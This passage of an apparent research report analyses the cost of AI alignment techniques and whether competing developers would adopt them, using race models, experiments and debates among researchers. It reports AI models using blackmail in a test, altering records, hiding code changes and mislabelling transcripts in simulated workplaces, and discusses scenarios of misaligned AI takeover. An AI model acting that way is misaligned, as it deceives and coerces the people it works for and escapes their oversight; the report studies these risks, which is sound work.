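The cheaper training also generalised better. The model trained on advice did better in a broad automated audit of its behaviour, while training on examples resembling the test did not improve audit results. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained partly on test-like examples, almost never used blackmail in the test, but in situations very different from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. A developer who looked only at the blackmail test would have thought the problem was solved and greatly underestimated the cost of solving it.

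The team also wrote texts about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well. Training on both reduced one model's blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. In separate experiments, the benefits of training on constitutional documents survived later reinforcement learning. This matters for adoption because if later training erased the benefits, developers would have to keep repeating the technique.

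Kutasov and colleagues caution that they experimented mainly on small and medium-sized Claude models and have no systematic evidence on how the methods work at larger scales. They don't expect the methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its other training rewards cheating. They also warn that developers are rapidly adding new kinds of training to make models more capable, so safety examples that were broad enough before may not stay broad enough. In that case alignment training would be a recurring cost. Finally, details specific to Anthropic might matter, so a rival that read the paper might have to repeat some of the research before the method worked on its own models.

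In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical alignment training after training each on a different set of documents about how it should behave. The models ended up with different values. Copying a competitor's alignment training could therefore be difficult, because a company that copied only the final stage, even perfectly, could get a different result.

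Later evidence from Anthropic is less encouraging than the results on blackmail. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic published case studies of leading models in simulated workplaces, where some models altered records, hid a code change or falsely labelled a transcript. In December, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Careful training can carry over to some new situations, as it did in the advice experiment, but developers can't yet count on this.

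### From partial techniques to a full solution

Most of the measured costs are low, but the techniques measured solve only part of the alignment problem. InstructGPT, for example, usually followed a user's instructions even when doing so could lead to harm. We can't estimate the cost of a complete solution by adding up these costs, because the missing parts may cost the most.

Hubinger told Transformer that supervising systems more capable than people is the crucial problem, and that nobody has yet seen how current methods will cope with it. Greenblatt said that basic methods of using AI to help supervise AI had worked better than expected, but that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far beyond human ability. A technique that solved this problem might need many more human checks, much more computing or a slower way of building models. The figures above do not include these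 additional demands.

The published figures may also be low because developers are more likely to refine, deploy and measure a technique that seems to reduce a model's abilities only slightly than one that would halve them. The losses from techniques already in products are therefore weak evidence about the losses that techniques rejected early would have caused.

But a better technique need not cost more than a worse one. The advice conversations produced broader improvements with a small fraction of the data. The cost of Anthropic's misuse filter fell by a factor of almost 30 in about a year, once engineers had a working design and a reason to make it cheaper. A known alignment solution might also start out expensive and become cheaper, but a developer in a close race would have to decide whether to use it before the cost fell.

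Developers have published much less about how long their safety work takes than about how it affects test scores and how much computing it needs, although delay is the effect most likely to use up a developer's lead over its competitors.

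## When a competing developer would pay

A developer that would readily adopt an alignment solution if it had no competitors may refuse if adopting it means losing to a rival. But it also has a selfish reason to adopt the solution, because an AI system that escapes human control could ruin the company along with everyone else. Economists and AI researchers have built mathematical models of this trade-off. A simple game devised for this report shows how it works.

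### A game with two developers

Two equally strong developers compete to build the first very powerful AI system. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0, but after a catastrophe both get 0. Each decides whether to use a known alignment technique. A system built with the technique never causes a catastrophe, while a winning system built without it causes one with probability p. If both developers use the technique, or neither does, each has a 1/2 chance of winning. If only one uses it, the delay or expense lowers that developer's chance to q < 1/2.

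If the rival adopts the technique, a developer that also adopts it can expect 1/2. A developer that skips it wins with probability 1 − q but keeps the prize only if no catastrophe follows, so it can expect (1 − q)(1 − p). Adopting is at least as good when

p ≥ 1 − 1/(2(1 − q))

If the rival does not adopt, a developer that adopts can expect q, and one that skips the technique can expect (1 − p)/2. Adopting is then at least as good when

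p ≥ 1 − 2q

| Lone adopter's chance of winning (q) | Adopt if the rival does, when p is at least | Adopt even if the rival does not, when p is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.375 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.17 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

If the technique is expensive, with q = 0.2, and p is below 0.375, neither developer adopts it, although both would gain if both did. At p = 0.3, for example, each can expect 0.35 if neither adopts and 0.5 if both do. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to adopt the technique would not solve it, because each developer does better by skipping the technique even when it is sure that the other will use it.

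If p is between 0.375 and 0.6, each developer adopts only if it is assured that the other will. At p = 0.5, a developer gets 0.5 from adopting and 0.4 from skipping if its rival adopts, but 0.2 from adopting and 0.25 from skipping if its rival skips. A believable promise to adopt is enough in this range, without a penalty. Above 0.6, each developer adopts regardless of what the other does.

A technique that puts its adopter at less of a disadvantage lowers both thresholds and brings them closer together. With q = 0.4, assurance from a rival changes the decision only if p is between about 0.17 and 0.2. Promises between rivals therefore matter most when the disadvantage is large. If there is no disadvantage, q is 0.5 and any danger is sufficient reason to adopt.

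A developer's decision depends on its own estimate of p. A company that puts the danger at 10 per cent will skip the technique at q = 0.2 or q = 0.4, even if the true figure is 70 per cent.

### How much of the danger a developer counts

A developer that loses control of a powerful system would lose its business and perhaps its employees' lives, so it has a selfish reason to prevent this. A factory that dumps waste into a river has little such reason to stop, because it may suffer almost none of the harm. Without a rival, the developer in the game would use the technique at any p above zero.

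A competing developer still does not count the hazard externality, which is the part of the risk that falls on others. Suppose that p = 0.3 and q = 0.2, that both developers plan to adopt the technique, and that one then secretly skips it. Its own expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.56, while its rival's falls from 0.5 to 0.2. Everyone outside the industry now faces a 24 per cent chance of catastrophe, which neither company includes in its calculation.

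A developer might also ignore the danger to itself. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the shared catastrophe doesn't affect the decision to launch. A developer that expects its rival to launch an equally dangerous system faces the same danger whether it launches first or second, so the danger gives it no reason to wait. A working alignment technique changes this, because a developer that uses it and wins can prevent the catastrophe. The paper's argument therefore applies better to when companies will launch dangerous systems than to whether they would make them safe if they could.

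*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result about companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In its model, when the number of companies is above a critical level, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a company even if it had dropped out, so companies "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This could explain why some AI executives warn of disaster while investing billions. It also gives companies a selfish reason to ask for common rules.

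*Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a description of the race. It argues that people overestimate the benefits of racing and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. In the two-developer game, each developer takes its rival's choice as fixed. If skipping the technique led the rival to skip it as well, a developer would get 1/2 by adopting and (1 − p)/2 by skipping, so adopting would be better at any p above zero. A developer's self-interest therefore depends partly on whether its rival can see what it does and respond.

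### How close the race is, and how bad it is to lose

In the game, a company adopts either the whole technique or none of it. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead lets each team choose how much safety to give up. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates that model. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's s is also the probability of avoiding disaster. Enmity (e) measures how bad a team thinks it is for a rival to win. At e = 1, losing is as bad as a disaster, and at e = 0.4 it is 40 per cent as bad.

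Suppose that the teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win by choosing a level just below s − Δ. Its expected payoff would then be almost s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it loses. It prefers to lose as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader can choose a safety level of up to Δ/e, or 1 if that is lower, without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.2 and e = 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If e is 0.4, the chance falls to 50 per cent.

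Averaged over random capabilities between 0 and 1, the formula gives these chances of disaster:

| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Losing is as bad as disaster (e = 1) | 67% | 83% |
| Losing is half as bad (e = 0.5) | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams make a close second place more likely. The risk falls when safety requires giving up less capability. If capabilities range from 0 to 4 instead of 0 to 1, full safety takes up a quarter as much of the range, and the risk with two teams and e = 1 drops from 67 to 23 per cent. *Racing to the precipice* also found that teams can be more dangerous when they know more about each other, because a leader that knows its rival is close behind can take almost no safety precautions without losing its lead.

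The results of both the model and the two-developer game depend heavily on what the loser gets. Suppose the loser in the two-developer game receives 0.5 instead of nothing when no catastrophe occurs. With q = 0.2, the threshold for adopting alongside a rival then falls from 0.375 to about 0.19, and the threshold for adopting alone falls from 0.6 to about 0.43. Companies that expect several developers to share the market should therefore be much more willing to make sacrifices for alignment than companies that expect one winner to take everything.

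Bova and colleagues propose changing the prize itself through a Windfall Clause, a commitment by each firm to donate much of any extremely large profits to good causes. If firms pledge a share τ and consider the donations w times as bad as a disaster, enmity is multiplied by

(1 − τ)/(1 − τw)

Pledging half the windfall, with w = 0.4, reduces an enmity of 1 to 0.625. A leader ahead by 0.2 can then maintain a safety level of 0.32 instead of 0.2. If no firm has yet taken a clear lead, Bova and colleagues can often find a clause that produces full safety and also raises every firm's expected payoff. The pledge would take effect only if all competitors signed. It also has to remain enforceable after one firm wins, when the winner might be powerful enough to disrupt any legal proceedings against it.

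### The number and strength of rivals

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total among more firms shifts resources towards speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is riskier. Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on risk depends on the number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because the firms spend part of them on safety. According to the University of Chicago article, policy might therefore combine limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain.

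Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, ask how the price of computing affects safety. Each developer in their model buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning is its share of the total performance. Its odds of not causing a disaster are

S = A · X^α / P^θ

where X is the computing it spends on safety, P is the performance of its system, and A is the productivity of safety work. The exponent α measures how quickly safety improves with computing, and a similar exponent, β, does the same for performance. The safety tax is θ. If it is high, a developer has to spend much more on safety as its system improves. It can even be negative if only safe products perform well in the market, as may be true of driverless cars.

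If a developer doubles its spending on both safety and performance, its odds of avoiding disaster change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). With α = β = 0.5, the odds fall by 29 per cent if θ = 2 and rise by 19 per cent if θ = 0.5. Between identical developers, cheaper computing therefore makes the race more dangerous when θ exceeds α/β and safer when θ is below it. An alignment technique that stays cheap as systems improve has a low θ, so the falling price of computing would help its adoption. A technique that needs ever more human checking would have a high θ.

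A large enough subsidy to one developer brings the chance of disaster arbitrarily close to zero, because its competitors can no longer keep up and it can afford to spend on safety. A small subsidy may do harm. Even helping the developer that fears disaster more can backfire, because its less worried rival then cuts safety to keep up. Jensen and colleagues checked these claims numerically at many parameter values but did not prove them. They also assume that better performance benefits a developer only by raising its chance of winning. If a leader earns more by moving faster even when it is unchallenged, a large lead improves safety less.

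### Restraint that depends on the rival

Real companies can watch each other and change course. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances by itself at a fraction g of full speed. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. They can race at full speed or pace themselves by keeping capability level with safety knowledge.

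The result depends on g, a, b and h. A firm's profit grows at rate a with its own capability and shrinks at rate b with its rival's, where a is greater than b. The effective hazard, h, is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing as valuable as it is under the actual risk.

If h is below (1 − g)(a − b), the firms cannot sustain pacing, because each would earn more by racing even if its rival raced too. If h is above (1 − g)a, permanent racing by both firms is not an equilibrium, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does. Between these values, both racing and pacing can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other. With a = 2, b = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1.

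These ranges correspond to the three regions of the two-developer game. In the middle range, a firm cannot secure the better outcome by itself. With h = 0.9, for example, a leader whose rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if it slows down and 0.3448 if it races. This difference of only 1.5 per cent is enough to keep a profit-maximising firm racing.

Faster safety progress makes pacing easier, with the boundaries falling to 0.1 and 0.2 at g = 0.9. In the middle range, pacing is harder when firms can keep their progress secret. If g is 0.5 and a firm can hide its internal progress for six months, it can build a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival notices. The rival may then start racing, but the first firm keeps its lead. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could benefit from letting outside evaluators report on their unreleased models.

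Firms in this model wait for safety knowledge that they get for free, while a developer that adopts a known technique would pay for it. Both must decide whether to accept a delay that a rival might exploit. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that firms consider only their own lost profits. A firm that cared about the rest of society would be more willing to delay.

### What a month of delay is worth

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies these forces. The model covers a takeoff period, which starts when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs decide how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Going slower leaves more time for safety research, but also lengthens the time people live with dangerous systems and reduces a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize.

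In Gan's model, three racing labs take 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. If they follow a common rule chosen to maximise their joint value, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6 per cent. Gan took the figures for racing labs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the importance of the prize so that the model would reproduce them. They are therefore not predictions of the model, whose contribution is the comparison with other arrangements.

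| Arrangement | Computing spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 75% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 53% |
| Four or five labs race | 95% | 81% |
| Three labs race but must spend 25% on safety, not 5% | 75% | 54% |
| One lab slows to the level of the common rule | 35% at the other two | 57% |
| All three follow the common rule | 0.06% | 6% |

Requiring every lab to spend five times as much on safety reduces the risk by 21 percentage points, far less than the common rule does. The labs respond by moving computing power from serving customers to capability research, which cancels part of the benefit. Restraint by one lab achieves 27 per cent of the common rule's reduction in risk.

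Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about restraint by one firm. In their model, if a firm convincingly commits to moving more slowly, its competitors slow down too. Gan finds that when one of three similar labs slows down slightly, the others also slow down if the prize is worth more than three times a lab's other business, and speed up if it is worth less. In Gan's main case, the prize is worth exactly three times a lab's other business.

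A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if slowing down reduces the hazard by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of labs, and r is the rate at which they discount future income, 0.25 per cent a month. The value of a head start, κ, is 0.075 per month, so a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5. The prize's share of the industry's value, π, is one half. With three labs, the hurdle is about 8.3 per cent a month. Under a common rule it is only 0.25 per cent, because the industry counts the whole hazard and some lab wins the prize however fast the labs move.

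The contest for the prize and the hazard externality reinforce each other. Removing only the contest from Gan's model lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 per cent. If labs still compete for the prize but each counts all the hazard it creates, the chance falls to 33 per cent. When the effects are averaged over both orders of removal, the contest accounts for 65 per cent of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule. In a version where racing carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, the contest's share is only 44 per cent.

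Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety audits signed in September 2026. In the model, the accord would not slow the race, because each lab would gain just as much from going faster. Its audits could still reduce risk by increasing safety effort, but the model does not measure how well they would work.

In Gan's model, a month of delay helps only a little because safety research progresses gradually. A known solution would remove a lab's whole contribution to the danger at once. Gan does not examine this case, but the model's formulas allow a rough calculation. If only one of the three labs adopts the solution, the chance of avoiding catastrophe rises from 25 to about 40 per cent. If adopting it delays that lab by three months, the lab's chance of winning the prize falls from 33 to 29 per cent and the value of its business falls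 by about 8 per cent. On these figures, the lab should adopt the solution out of self-interest alone.

The next table shows the longest delay a lone adopter would accept in this calculation, with the value of a head start held constant.

| Chance of catastrophe if all three labs race | Longest acceptable delay |
|---|---|
| 75% | 19 months |
| 25% | 3.5 months |
| 10% | 1.3 months |
| 5% | 0.6 months |

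A lab that believes the danger is 25 per cent would barely accept a three-month delay, and a lab that believes it is 10 per cent would not. The result also depends on the value of a head start. Gan's own 25 per cent case assumes a much lower value, which raises the longest acceptable delay to about 17 months. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but they suggest that a competing developer that took the danger seriously would accept a complete solution much more readily than a general slowdown.

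### How people behave in a race

The models assume that developers calculate correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave. They recruited participants online, matched them in pairs, and asked each to play a company in a technological race. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

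Players also earned points in each round. If both chose Safe, they got 1 each. If both chose Unsafe, they got 2 each. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player got 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. But a winner or tied player could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

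Expected earnings for players who make the same choice in every round show what kind of game each group faced. These earnings are calculated for a nine-round race, the expected length.

| Maximum risk | Safe against Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

At 10 per cent, Unsafe is better whatever the other player does. At 60 and 90 per cent, a player does better by matching the other player's choice, as in the middle region of the two-developer game.

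The main analysis covered 338 participants and 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards. Participants chose Unsafe about 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and about 56 per cent of the time at both 60 and 90 per cent. Fernández Domingos and Han predicted before the experiment that people would play more safely at 90 per cent than at 60, but they found no difference. One reason may be that the two games had a similar structure. Participants' willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task, did not predict Unsafe choices.

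The rival's last move was a much better predictor. In one regression, the odds that a participant chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had chosen it. One would expect this when the best choice depends on what the other player will do.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. In the most detailed regression, players who were further behind were more likely to choose Unsafe after a round in which both had played Safe, but the result was barely significant (p = 0.048). It was not significant when the regression left out the player's first move, and in a simpler regression the association was slightly reversed. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed.

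The experiment leaves out the risk of ruining a rival or the public, which is what most distinguishes AI from an ordinary business gamble. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it. The participants were also playing for a few pounds, not running companies with boards, lawyers and safety teams. They tended to copy a rival's unsafe choice, which is useful evidence about the middle region, but the experiment cannot show how often real developers are in that region.

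### When developers disagree about the danger

In most of these models, all developers share the same view of the danger, but real estimates vary widely. Gan cites Greenblatt's figure of 75 per cent for a takeoff with almost no safety effort, and a 25 per cent estimate by the forecasting group Samotsvety for a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 per cent. These figures measure different things, but if developers used them as p in the two-developer game with q = 0.2, a developer using the first would adopt regardless of its rival, while one using any of the others would not adopt at all.

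A sceptical developer can also deter a more worried rival from adopting the technique. Suppose that q = 0.2 and that one developer believes p is 0.5 while the other believes it is 0.2. The sceptic will skip the technique whatever its rival does. The worried developer would adopt it if its rival did, but not alone. So neither uses the technique, even though one of them thinks an unaligned winner has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe.

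## Making safety cheap enough that agreement matters less

Many alignment researchers hope to reduce the need for trust between rivals by reducing what developers must give up to align their systems. They reason that whether a developer adopts a technique depends on the size of that sacrifice, which research can reduce. Once it is small enough, a developer will adopt the technique out of self-interest, whatever its rivals do. They conclude that research can replace some of the promises, treaties and laws that would otherwise be necessary.

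The two-developer game quantifies the third step. If a lone adopter's chance of winning rises from 20 to 40 per cent, the estimate of danger at which a developer adopts regardless of its rival falls from 60 to 20 per cent. A developer in this game will accept a drop in its chance of winning of up to half its estimate of the danger. If it puts the danger at 10 per cent, it will let its chance fall from 50 to 45 per cent, and if it puts the danger at 5 per cent, only to 47.5 per cent. Sceptical developers will therefore use a technique unprompted only if it barely reduces their chance of winning.

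*Alignment is not all you need*, a LessWrong post, warns that the pressure to be first could keep developers from implementing even a known solution properly. A technique that requires fewer resources doesn't remove that pressure, but it reduces what a developer can gain by skipping the technique or implementing it poorly.

### Christiano's case for a small gap

Paul Christiano explains how research and agreement are related in *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*. He measures a system's efficiency by comparing its cost with that of the cheapest system that can do the same task, and its safety by the share of its output that the user keeps. If an AI produces $100 of value but diverts $20 to its own goals, its safety is 80 per cent.

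If safe systems were as efficient as any others, the most serious risks would be dealt with no matter how badly society coordinated. If they are less efficient, people who invest in unsafe systems grow richer faster, and everyone else has to restrain them somehow. Christiano thinks society has a good chance of handling a 10 per cent gap in efficiency but probably can't handle a tenfold gap.

Christiano estimates that a tenfold advantage in today's economy would multiply the relative influence of unsafe investments by between 30 and 1,000 every decade. If those investments started out a thousandth as large as all the others, then ten years later they would be between 3 and 100 per cent as large. On the same assumptions, an advantage of about 10 per cent would raise their relative influence by less than a tenth in a decade, which leaves plenty of time to respond.

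Weak forms of coordination could also make up for a small efficiency gap between safe and unsafe systems. Christiano expects engineers to prefer projects they think benefit people, which would make hiring slightly harder for unsafe projects. Regulation would only have to make those projects a little more difficult, and the most efficient jurisdictions could impose it without a global treaty. Christiano therefore thinks researchers should aim to raise the efficiency of safe systems from 10 to 90 per cent. Going from 1 to 10 per cent would achieve much less, and reaching 100 may be unnecessary.

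The 10 per cent figure is a political judgement, not a result of the calculation. The calculation also describes a long contest for wealth, whereas frontier developers may be competing to be first. Christiano considers a sudden takeoff unlikely, but discusses a case in which the leading project could take over the world in one week with an unsafe system. A safe system with a tenth of the efficiency might need ten weeks, which would be tolerable unless a competitor was close behind.

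In 2017 Christiano proposed that researchers aim for a stricter target, where the share of resources spent on alignment shrinks towards zero as systems become more powerful. One reason was that people can usually tell whether a technique is competitive, but if it isn't, they find it very hard to predict how far it will fall short. Someone who settles for a technique because the extra resources it needs are probably small enough can easily be too optimistic.

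### Is easier alignment enough?

The AI researcher Andrew Critch doubted that aligning individual systems would prevent disaster. Critch's essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (March 2021) describes a scenario in which companies hand their management over to AI systems, which trade with one another ever faster. Each AI keeps its company's board reasonably happy, but together the companies form a "production web" that people can no longer stop and that gradually uses up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen humans need.

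Christiano replied that these AI systems were simply misaligned. An aligned AI chief executive would explain the danger to the board, and if food were running out, it would focus on securing food. In Christiano's reading, the companies in the story accept poorer alignment because it makes them more productive. Alignment that reduced productivity less would change that choice and make the disaster less likely.

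Critch answered that the boards would already have told their AI managers to act without consulting them, because competitors' managers were doing so. In Critch's view, companies would make their systems reliable enough to protect their own competitive position, but that level of reliability could fall well short of what humanity needs to survive.

Part of the dispute is about whether alignment comes in degrees. Critch thinks it does, and objects to treating almost complete alignment as complete. A system that does what its owner intends in 9,999 decisions out of 10,000 will still go wrong about 100 times in a million. Critch also thinks the world needs to be good at both alignment and cooperation. Christiano agrees with most of this, but thinks work on alignment compares well with work on coordination. They leave open how alignment affects the date of deployment, partly because companies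 keep their plans confidential.

Christiano's reply is convincing if developers must use the technique fully or not at all. If they can use it partially, Critch's threshold becomes important. A company would pay for alignment until further improvement stopped benefiting the company. A lower price would bring it closer to full adoption, but the last part of the technique might still protect only outsiders.

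### When safety pays for itself

The strategy would work best if the technique brought in more money than it cost. Some people in the field use the term "alignment windfall" for an investment that a company expects both to help align very powerful AI and to improve its finances within 3 to 12 months.

Elicit has tried to build a business on an AI research assistant whose work people can check. Its software divides a research task into small steps, such as finding studies and extracting their results, and solves each step separately. People can check these steps more easily than one long answer from a large model. Elicit's customers stake their reputations on the results, so they will pay for accuracy and transparency. But customers who check a summary of medical studies know what a good answer looks like, and people may not be able to check a superhuman system's work in the same way.

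Companies can only profit from safety methods they know about. Start-ups tend to look a month or two ahead, and a company that discovers a profitable safety method has a reason to keep it secret. Researchers can therefore change what companies do just by finding and publicising such methods. A known alignment solution has already been found and publicised, but whether it would be profitable is still uncertain.

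*The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024), by the technology company AE Studio, argues that some alignment techniques will also make AI systems more capable. AE Studio surveyed more than 100 grant-funded alignment researchers, and about 65 per cent disagreed that work on capabilities and work on alignment are mutually exclusive. In the best case AE Studio can imagine, a technique would remove the risk of extinction and improve systems so much that every serious competitor would have to use it.

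Every major lab now trains its models on human feedback because doing so makes a better product. AE Studio's main example besides this is rewarding a model for each step of its reasoning instead of only for its final answer. AE Studio credits this method with making OpenAI's o1 models better at solving problems and four times as good on a test of resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Resistance to jailbreaks mainly prevents misuse, so the example doesn't establish that a model's own aims improved.

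AE Studio, which has an interest in the claim, later compared alignment to the F-16 fighter in *Alignment can be the "Military-Grade Engineering" of AI*. Military leaders at first dismissed the aircraft's designers as naive for insisting on a light airframe, but the constraint became an advantage. The comparison is hopeful, since being light directly helps a fighter turn, and it is uncertain whether alignment would improve AI in a similar way.

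Commenters on AE Studio's first essay raised sharper objections. One considered an AI agent that reviews each plan before acting on it. The review makes the agent more capable if it catches mistakes, but checking the plan's ethics as well takes slightly longer than checking only whether it will work. The ethics check therefore still has a small positive alignment tax.

Another commenter pointed out that a company has to compare the technique with other uses of the same money. Suppose $10 million spent on the technique would make a product 2 per cent better, while the same sum spent on ordinary research would make it 3 per cent better. A company interested only in performance would skip the technique even though it improves the product. AE Studio replied that some alignment techniques might be the most cost-effective way to improve certain abilities. That is possible, but it is a much stronger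 claim than saying that alignment makes products better.

### Winning because others cannot deploy

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI, argued in 2023 that developers had another selfish reason to adopt alignment measures, because society cares a great deal about safety and would not let a company deploy a system with, say, a 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity. As AI became more powerful, he argued, the press, employees, boards and national security officials would start to take notice. He compared this with the covid pandemic, when Americans went from near-indifference in February 2020 to lockdowns a few weeks later.

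Developers would then need a solution that nearly everyone accepted. Current methods rely on people judging a system's work, and nobody can reliably judge 100,000 lines of code too complicated to understand. A company that said its system would "probably not" go haywire might have to keep it off the market. Whoever solved alignment convincingly could deploy first and beat their competitors.

Suppose that in the two-developer game q is 0.2 and both developers put the danger at only 10 per cent. If neither adopts, each can expect 0.45. A lone adopter can expect 0.2, so neither has a reason to adopt first. But if the government might block an unaligned winner and leave it with nothing, adopting alone becomes the better choice once the chance of being blocked reaches about 56 per cent.

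Events since 2023 support about half of Aschenbrenner's prediction. Concern did spread, and after the Hugging Face attack in 2026 the leaders of the four biggest American labs endorsed a slower pace. But developers have kept deploying systems whose alignment nobody considers solved. A ban on sales would also not stop a company from using an unaligned system for its own research. A known solution would strengthen the argument in one respect, because governments find it easier to refuse permission to a careless company when a safe alternative exists.

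### Spending safety on performance

A safety improvement can also encourage developers to take more risk. Robert Trager and colleagues studied this effect in the model behind the *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (2022), an interactive tool published by GovAI, an AI governance research institute. Modeling Cooperation, which built the tool with Trager, introduces it with a puzzle in which researchers discover how to align many, but not all, AI systems with little loss of performance, and tell every company and government. Several years later, the systems that companies deploy are as risky as before.

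In the model, each company chooses how much safety to give up for better performance. The discovery makes systems safer at every level of performance. A company can keep its performance the same and gain the extra safety, or it can build a more powerful system that is as risky as the old one. Competition pushes companies towards the more powerful system, an effect called risk compensation. Drivers with seat belts may also take more risks, but they usually keep some of the safety benefit, whereas competing AI companies could lose all of it.

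A simplified example shows how this could happen. Suppose that each unit of performance adds a fixed amount, c, to a system's chance of causing a disaster. Two identical developers choose their performance, and each one's chance of winning is its share of the total. The winner gets the prize only if its system causes no disaster. A developer with performance P, whose rival has performance P′, can expect

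P/(P + P′) × (1 − cP)

If each developer makes its best choice given the other's, they choose the same P, and cP = 1/3. The chance of disaster is therefore one in three whatever the value of c. If a discovery halves c, both developers double their performance and the risk stays the same.

This stops once developers can't improve performance any further, a limit that Modeling Cooperation calls the performance boundary. The table uses an assumed boundary of 100 units.

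| Danger added by each unit of performance | Performance each developer chooses | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33 | 33% |
| 0.5% | 67 | 33% |
| 0.25% | 100 | 25% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 10% |

The first improvement, from 1 to 0.5 per cent, does not reduce the risk, but later ones do because developers are by then already building the most powerful systems they can. Modeling Cooperation reaches the odd conclusion that small safety improvements help most when companies care little about safety. Such companies are already at that limit, whereas cautious companies still have room to take more risk.

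Compensation is complete in this example because of the formula for winning, but it may be incomplete in reality. Modeling Cooperation also describes a case in which a discovery raises the total risk, but considers it highly unlikely in practice because it requires such restrictive assumptions. However, the model leaves out the possibility that safety research itself pushes the performance boundary outwards, which would allow some compensation even there.

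Risk compensation is a much stronger objection to a partial improvement than to a complete solution. The puzzle concerns a breakthrough that leaves some systems unaligned. If a technique aligned every system that used it, c would be zero and a more powerful system would be no more likely to turn against people. Developers could still compensate by testing less or by using the technique on fewer systems, but the improvement would then be partial because they would not have adopted it in full.

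Partial improvements in alignment have another danger, which Krueger (2023), in *Sociotechnical AI safety*, calls the "ditch of danger". A badly aligned system is not worth deploying because it doesn't do what anyone wants. A better aligned one does many useful things, so companies have a huge incentive to deploy it even though it is still not trustworthy. Krueger gives the example of a developer that could earn a billion dollars from a system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. With about eight billion people alive, that amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, but a selfish developer would count almost none of them. Cheap alignment therefore helps only if it makes systems trustworthy.

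### Does solving alignment bring danger forward?

In *Safety isn't safety without a social model* (2024), Critch argues that no technical advance in AI is safe in itself, because its effect depends on who uses it and for what. An obedient AI, for example, will help its user write code for an unsafe AI. Critch adds that progress in alignment almost always speeds up AI development, because companies immediately use it to ship products and build better tools for their own developers.

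A commenter answered that Critch was describing a case in which alignment succeeded and something else went wrong. If AI that pursues the wrong goal is a much bigger danger than AI that obeys the wrong people, then making AI more obedient helps on average, even if it also speeds up development. This reply is sound, but Critch's point still matters for adoption, because a developer that has aligned its own systems can use them to build the next generation faster, which leaves its rivals less time to align theirs.

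In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano guesses that his several years of work on training from human feedback and on early language models brought powerful AI forward by a few days. A critic replied that this training made ChatGPT successful and so led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano answered that $10 billion was only 2 to 5 per cent of the critic's estimate of total investment in 2023, enough to bring powerful AI forward by a week or two. The critic thought the money would do more harm because more of it would go directly into building AGI.

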